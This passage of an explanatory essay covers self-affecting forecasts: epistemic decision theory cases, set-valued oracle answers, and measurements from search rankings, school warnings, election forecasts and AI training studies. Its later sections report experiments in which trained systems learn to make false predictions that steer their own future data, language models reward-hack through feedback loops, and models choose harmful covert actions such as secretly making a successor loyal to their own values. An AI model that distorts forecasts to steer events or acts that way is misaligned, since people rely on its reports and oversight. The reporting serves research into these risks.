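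The network's executives therefore tell reporters to reduce every honest forecast by 10%. An honest forecast of 21 becomes 18.9, and 19.8 runs follow. The number of runs now falls by 5.5% a week and halves in about 12 weeks, so the bias has made the repelling fixed point attracting.

One of Demski's two objections is that the published numbers are no longer really forecasts. People want probabilities to match how often things happen, but the network chooses its numbers to influence events instead.

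The other objection is that viewers may notice the reduction and reverse it. They then react to the honest number, so bank runs grow by 5% a week again, and the published forecasts fall about 14% below the number of runs that follow, up from 5% before the reduction. The bias works only if the world reacts to the published number itself, as a motor does. An audience may instead react to what it thinks the forecaster really believes.

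### Is it rational to hold a belief for its effects?

Philosophers have studied similar choices in *epistemic decision theory*, which applies decision theory to beliefs and treats accuracy as the only thing of value. A person's *credence* in a statement is how strongly she believes it, from 0 to 1. In 2013, Hilary Greaves published several cases in which a credence affects its own accuracy or the accuracy of other credences.

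In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence x is therefore a fixed point, with an expected squared error of x(1 − x). This error is zero if he is certain of success or certain of failure, and 0.25 if his credence is 0.5. Causal and evidential versions of epistemic decision theory both require him to be certain, but neither determines whether he should be certain of success or of failure.

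In *Imps*, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that the first child is there is x, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2. If her credences about the ten match these probabilities, her total expected squared error is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2).

The error is 2.5 if she believes what she can see, that there is a child in front of her, and only 1 if she is certain there is none. By denying this one obvious truth, she can be exactly right about ten other things. The causal and evidential versions both recommend taking this "epistemic bribe", because her credence causes the children's behaviour and is therefore also evidence of it. They could disagree if a credence were only a sign of the outcome, for example because one personality trait made people both confident and skilful.

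Most philosophers find it irrational to accept the bribe. Greaves took the case as evidence that epistemic rationality is not simply the pursuit of accurate beliefs. *FixDT* also rules out accepting the bribe, because the first child is there whatever Emily believes, so only x = 1 is a fixed point. In Bob's case, *FixDT* permits every credence and then selects certainty of success, assuming he wants to survive.

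Michael Caie drew a more radical conclusion from related cases, arguing that a rational person may sometimes violate the laws of probability. Suppose a yoga student will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will manage it is at most 50%. If her credences in success and failure must add up to 100%, her total squared error is at least 0.5. If she gives success 50% and failure 0%, she succeeds and her error is only 0.25.

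Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, rejects the pursuit of accuracy instead. In her main example, the student's chance of managing the handstand equals her credence, as in *Leap*. Carr gives three arguments that she may rationally be unsure:

- She may have good evidence that she is the kind of person who stays unsure in such situations.
- What she has learnt favours neither success nor failure.
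- It would be strange if the same evidence supported both complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

Carr concludes that a rational belief follows the evidence, even when another belief would certainly be more accurate. Philosophers have justified the laws of probability by arguing that beliefs which violate them are needlessly inaccurate. Carr accepts that her view leaves these arguments in need of a new justification, because they also depend on how accurate a belief would be in situations where nobody holds it.

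Another of her examples is a problem for fixed points. Suppose adopting a credence of 79% makes the true chance 79%, but adopting any other credence makes the chance 50 percentage points higher or lower than that credence. Carr denies that your evidence supports 79%. If she is right, a belief can be the only self-consistent one and still lack support from your evidence. This matters less for a public forecast, because readers want a number that is right once they have read it, and 79% is the only such number.

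Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend the pursuit of accuracy by separating a belief from the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective follows a shopper and writes down what he buys. If the shopper has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in his purchase, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. They argue that a belief is like the detective's record and is good if it fits the world, while adopting a belief is an act and is good if it has good effects. Emily would get more accuracy by accepting the bribe, but she would then hold a belief about the child that she knows is wrong.

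On their view, a person is epistemically irrational if she ought to consider some other credence more accurate than her own, given what she knows about the chances. If she knows how the chances react to her credence, she passes this test exactly when f(p) = p. Konek and Levinstein therefore hold the belief's effect fixed, while the theories that recommend the bribe optimise through it. Their test resembles the requirement that a choice be ratifiable. They also apply it to *Promotion*, another of Greaves's cases, in which Alice's boss is less likely to promote her the more confident she is:

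| Case | Chance after adopting credence x | Lowest expected error | Credences that Konek and Levinstein permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | x | x = 0 or 1 | Any |
| Imps | 1 for the first child, 1 − x/2 for the others | x = 0 | x = 1 |
| Promotion | 1 − x | x = 1/2 | x = 1/2 |
| Promotion with a threshold | 1 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | x = 1/2 | None |

In the last row, Alice is irrational whatever she believes. Konek and Levinstein accept this, arguing that the world can sometimes make it impossible to be rational. *Counterfactualism Handout* defends the rival view that we should judge beliefs by what would be true if we held them.

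Under Konek and Levinstein's test, it is equally rational for the founder to believe 10%, 80% or 90%, so she can pick 90% because she wants to succeed. If an oracle picks for her, somebody has to decide whose interests count, because her competitors also read its forecasts and may want her to fail. By picking 90% to help her, the oracle would be pursuing a goal in the world, which an oracle is not meant to do.

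### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of picking one. Let C be the announced set and f(C) the chance of success after the announcement. Requiring only that f(C) be in C is too weak. The set of all probabilities from 0% to 100% always meets this requirement but gives the founder no information. The sets {10%} and {90%} also meet it, so the oracle would still have to choose.

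Heitzig therefore also considers what readers may do with the answer. Someone who hears "between 10% and 40%" may settle on a narrower range and act on that instead. The oracle should be right about the result of every such narrowing, and it should not list values that no narrowing could produce. This means that C must equal

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

the set of all the chances that could result if readers acted on some part C′ of the answer. The empty set is also a part of C. It represents a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline of 40%.

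The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that at least one set satisfies F(C) = C and that there is a smallest such set. It applies here because a larger set has more parts, so F(C) never shrinks when C grows. The theorem also guarantees a fixed point when a higher forecast never lowers the true probability.

The smallest self-consistent set, M, is the intersection of all sets C for which F(C) lies inside C. Since M lies inside every such C, so does F(M), which therefore lies inside M. This makes F(M) one of the sets C, so M also lies inside F(M), and the two are equal. Every self-consistent set is one of the sets C, so it contains M. M is never empty because it always contains the baseline. If the forecast has no effect, M contains only the true probability.

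The oracle can build M from below, starting with the empty set. To do this, it needs to know how people react to sets. Heitzig supposes that a vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls her chance towards 40%. If m is the midpoint between the lowest and highest announced values and w is the distance between them,

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The first stage contains only the baseline, 40%. If readers act on that number, the chance is 30.8%, so the second stage contains 30.8% and 40%. Announcing both would give a chance of 27.3%, and announcing 30.8% alone would give 22.7%, so the third stage contains all four values. Later stages add values closer and closer to 10% but never 10% itself, so Heitzig also includes any value that the stages approach.

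The final answer contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the baseline is below the repelling fixed point and the process never crosses it. Heitzig therefore also proposes an even-handed version, which starts with the baseline and all three fixed points and gives every value from 10% to 90%. If the oracle may report only unbroken intervals, the smallest answer is 10% to 40%.

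| Rule | Answer | Chance of success after announcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set | 10% to 26%, plus scattered values up to 40% | 22% |
| Smallest interval | 10% to 40% | 22% |
| Even-handed set | 10% to 90% | 41% |

### Is a fixed rule still a choice?

These rules leave the oracle no choice to make, but someone still has to choose the rule. The founder is almost twice as likely to succeed after the even-handed answer as after the smallest one. Heitzig leaves open which of the two should be the standard answer. Both treat success and failure alike, in that asking about the chance of failure would give the mirror image of the same answer, but they still affect the founder differently.

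The baseline also matters. Heitzig proves that the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there, provided that a higher forecast never lowers the chance, the reaction has no jumps, and the reaction to a set always lies within the range of reactions to its members. The founder would hear "10% to 79%" with a baseline of 79%, and "81% to 90%" with a baseline of 81%. The answer therefore depends on an arbitrary starting point again, although it now shows what that point was.

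A baseline describes how people behave when the oracle doesn't answer, so researchers could try to measure it. But the operators can influence that behaviour. If an oracle usually answers, investors may take its silence as bad news, and the operators could change the baseline by explaining the silence differently.

The oracle's estimates of f(C) are harder to check. It has to predict how people would react to many sets, but only the set it announces is ever tested. Like the mistaken hypothesis in *FixDT*, a false estimate could rule out a good answer without evidence ever contradicting it. Heitzig lists estimating these reactions as an open problem.

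Fixing the rule in advance still helps, because people can inspect it and have to choose it before they know most of the questions it will apply to, which makes it hard to favour a particular outcome. They lose this protection if they can try several rules on the same question and publish the answer they like best.

A set also leaves its readers to choose a forecast from it. After hearing "10% to 90%", the founder and her investors might all settle on 90%, which would make her chance of success 90%, or all on 10%, which would make it 10%. Heitzig's guarantee assumes that everyone narrows the answer the same way, so it doesn't cover a founder who settles on 90% while her investors settle on 10%.

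## Have these effects been measured?

To choose an answer for the founder, the oracle would need to know how people react to each possible forecast. Measuring this requires changing the forecast while keeping everything else the same. Comparing old forecasts with what happened is not enough. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will die, and doctors therefore withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient's death makes the forecast look accurate. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, and extra care prevents this, the forecast looks wrong.

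Better evidence exists, but it concerns several separate claims: that forecasts change outcomes, that trained systems learn to exploit this, and that predictions about AI systems change how those systems behave. The first may be true even if the second is false.

### Search rankings

The clearest measurements come from search engines. A ranking is partly a prediction of what people will want to click on, and it also affects what they click on. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect with a browser extension that 85 people used for up to five months. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results alone or rearranged them before they appeared, for example by swapping the first two. It recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google, and the analysis used 45,625.

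In its usual place, Google's first result received 43% of clicks. It received 24% when the extension moved it down one place, and about 16% when moved down two. Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, this extra content and a one-place drop together reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

In every arrangement, the result at the top received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe each ranking as close to performatively stable. An engine that put the most-clicked page first would keep whichever page it had started with. The clicks still contained some information about quality, because the result Google ranked first received more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when placed there. But the engine would have to try other orders to detect this.

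The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the participants may not be typical. However, the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places. The effect can be smaller elsewhere. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier, non-experimental estimate for search advertisements, in which the first slot got 0.48 more clicks per 100 views than the second, an increase of 21%.

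### Warnings about school dropouts

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted which pupils would finish high school on time. A prediction that a pupil would not was meant to prompt the school to help, so that the pupil graduated on time and the prediction turned out wrong. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the predictions had this effect.

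The system labelled pupils "high risk" if the upper end of its estimate for them fell below 78.5%. Pupils just below and just above this line were very similar, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be an effect of the label. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero as well as considerable improvements, so these results don't establish whether the labels helped.

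Perdomo and colleagues also describe two randomised trials of similar systems. One covered 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, and around half of the schools adopted a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on other outcomes, such as suspensions or low grades. The other trial covered 41 schools over two years and had similar results.

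One possible reason is that a warning has no effect unless someone acts on it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the Wisconsin department did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did.

The Wisconsin scores were also too pessimistic. White pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating and non-White pupils given about a 60% chance both graduated about 80% of the time. Successful warnings would produce errors in this direction, but an effect of about five points is much too small to explain gaps of 45 and 20 points, unless help worked far better for pupils well below the threshold. So the errors are only weak evidence that the warnings worked.

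Farina and Perdomo cite both the search study and the school study when they call early theory's assumption of weak, smooth reactions "patently false in practice". The search study does show a strong reaction. In Wisconsin, pupils' priority certainly changed abruptly at the threshold, but the study could not establish a jump in how many graduated.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Herbert Simon's 1954 paper was about polls, which estimate each candidate's share of the vote. Many forecasters now publish each candidate's chance of winning, which is usually much further from 50% than their vote share. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes studied whether these probabilities discourage people from voting.

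They first showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%. Those who saw the same polling information presented as an 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6%. About 93% of people said they would vote, whichever type of forecast they saw.

In the second study, participants had to pay to vote rather than just say what they would do. In each of five rounds, 1,171 participants joined a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2) when it was 40 points away.

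Vote shares had no detectable effect on voting, but any effect was harder to detect because the vote shares in the game only ranged from 40% to 60%. For each percentage point away from 50%, the estimated drop in voting was 0.13 points for vote shares, not far below the 0.17 points for chances of winning.

Even a large effect on turnout may not change who wins. If a forecast keeps equal proportions of both candidates' supporters at home, the reaction map for the winner is almost flat. Westwood and colleagues found no sign in the game that the effect differed between teams that were ahead and teams that were behind. They suggest, however, that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences, though the game shows only that such an effect is possible.

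Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. But an exit poll is much more conclusive than a forecast. In American field experiments, telephone calls about a close race raised turnout among the people who answered. Postcards had no detectable effect, though some recipients may never have read them.

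On the night of the 2018 US House elections, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning because its program had misinterpreted partial counts. Their odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose briefly. The error apparently changed other people's forecasts quickly, but this is not evidence that it changed the election.

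### Training methods that bring steering back

Testing whether trained systems exploit such reactions requires different experiments. Oesterheld and colleagues' simulated forecasters misreported because they were designed to maximise their scores, and Hudson's networks learnt to manipulate because he let the training signal pass through the decision. Earlier, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had studied whether steering could return when the basic training method gave no reward for it (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020). "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that a system causes in its own future data.

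The first test is a simple prediction task. In each round, a system predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so its best predictions are both zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. That prediction raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round, but removes the first number's variance from the error in the next. If that variance is well above 0.25, a system whose objective includes error in future rounds should make the false prediction.

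Ordinary gradient training did not lead to steering, because it corrected each prediction using only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, in which many copies of the system learn at the same time. At regular intervals, the outer loop replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 faces easier rounds afterwards, so the outer loop tends to select it. With large populations, the systems often learnt to make the false prediction, although the measure of success had not changed.

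In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. It earns an average of 0 per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. It defected under the basic method, but often cooperated when they added the outer loop.

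This happened even when the outer loop compared agents after every round, before the benefit of cooperating arrived. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so is now receiving the reward for that. The outer loop then favours cooperation because it is a sign of a good situation, much as an evidential decision theorist would.

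Steering could also appear without an outer loop. A Q-learning agent that counted only current rewards should have learnt to defect, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that repeats its actions mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so its average reward for defecting may be no higher than for cooperating.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. The next learner to arrive gets the benefit of any sacrifice, so the outer loop is less likely to select the learner that made it. Context swapping reduced steering almost to the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exceptions involved small populations and very frequent selection, where cooperation still reached 20% in one case.

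Context swapping did not work well in a more complicated simulation of a news service. Each recommended article made readers more interested in its topic and affected how often similar readers came back. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop changed readers' interests more than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was lower.

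Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into this simulation, so it is not evidence of how much real recommenders change people's interests. It does show that developers need to check the whole training process, including how they choose between versions of a system.

Neither these experiments nor Hudson's tested a language model whose forecasts reach real readers, so they do not show whether such models steer outcomes. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* applies the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. But a model might cooperate because its training data contains much about the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation alone would not show that it distorts forecasts.

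Pan, Jones and colleagues found in *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that feedback from the world can lead language models to pursue a stated goal in unintended ways. Neither prompting nor larger models solved the problem. This evidence is related, but it does not concern forecasters rewarded for accuracy. A direct test would reward a language model for accuracy, vary whether people see its forecasts, and check whether the forecasts they see become less truthful in ways that make events more predictable.

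### Text about how AI systems behave

Language models learn from text that includes many stories and predictions about AI. If many of these describe AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, a model in the role of an AI assistant may do the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model. Each learnt from about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text) before any training as an assistant.

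One version learnt from ordinary web text and another from text without most discussion of AI. For the other two, Tice and colleagues added artificial documents to the ordinary text, with the additions making up about 1% of the total. The documents added for one version described AI systems that behaved badly, and those for the other described systems that behaved well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own values. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

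| Training text | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even on questions they did not cover. The evidence that gloomy text makes models worse is weaker. The documents about bad behaviour raised the rate of harmful choices by only six points, and only on questions they covered. With two options, a model choosing at random would make the harmful choice 50% of the time, so a score of 51% may mean that the model had no preference. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their error bars show only how much the results depended on the wording of the questions.

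Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 to 18 points, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so this result does not show that gloomy predictions were responsible.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training as assistants. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text made the harmful choice 34% of the time, and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. But the version trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier for later training to correct. However, some versions given documents about badly behaved AI only near the end of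 their initial training remained worse afterwards.

Good examples also worked when they were added late. When they appeared only in the last 1% of initial training, the model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time after assistant training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. The late version used about a tenth as much artificial text.

These are answers to short questions, and a model that answers well might still act badly during a long task. The models were also much smaller than leading ones, and their assistant training focused on preventing misuse, such as help with dangerous requests, rather than on the behaviour tested. Training on text about well-behaved AI did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on a narrow set of unsafe examples.

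### Is this a fixed point of self-prediction?

The experiment resembles part of a reaction map. Let m be the share of AI systems described in the training text that behave badly, and let f(m) be the share of harmful choices made by a model trained on that text. At a fixed point, where f(m) = m, the text would accurately describe the model trained on it.

As a rough illustration, suppose that only the artificial documents matter. The questions with matching documents then give f(0) = 9% and f(1) = 51%. If f were a straight line between these points,

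f(m) = 0.09 + 0.42m,

and the only fixed point would be about 15.5%. It would be attracting, because the slope is below 1. If people began with text in which every AI system behaved badly, then described each new model accurately and trained the next one on the new descriptions, the rate of harmful choices would fall from 51% to 30%, then 22%, and approach 15.5%. Gloomy text would do harm without being fully self-fulfilling.

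The real map f may be quite different. Every version except the filtered one was also trained on ordinary text about AI. Two points are also too few to show whether f is linear. After the assistant training, text about bad behaviour sometimes led to better behaviour than ordinary text did, so f may not even be increasing everywhere.

Tice and colleagues also ran only one step of the process. They did not train new models on descriptions of the finished ones, so the experiment cannot show where repeated training would lead.

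The documents described other AI systems, most of them imaginary, and explained why those systems chose one action over another. They did not forecast the model's own behaviour. The model may have copied the systems' behaviour or learnt from their reasons without forming any expectation about itself. Researchers could test whether such an expectation has a separate effect by keeping the examples and arguments the same and changing only a statement about how often this particular model would behave badly.

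Tice and colleagues count a model's answer to a question as its behaviour. Before the model is trained as an assistant, that answer is also its prediction of what an AI assistant would do, so the forecast and the act cannot differ as they could for the man in Damascus, who could expect to stay and then leave. To look for a fixed point in a language model, researchers would have to ask it how often it will make a harmful choice, observe what it does in separate tasks, and repeat both steps after telling it different things about itself.
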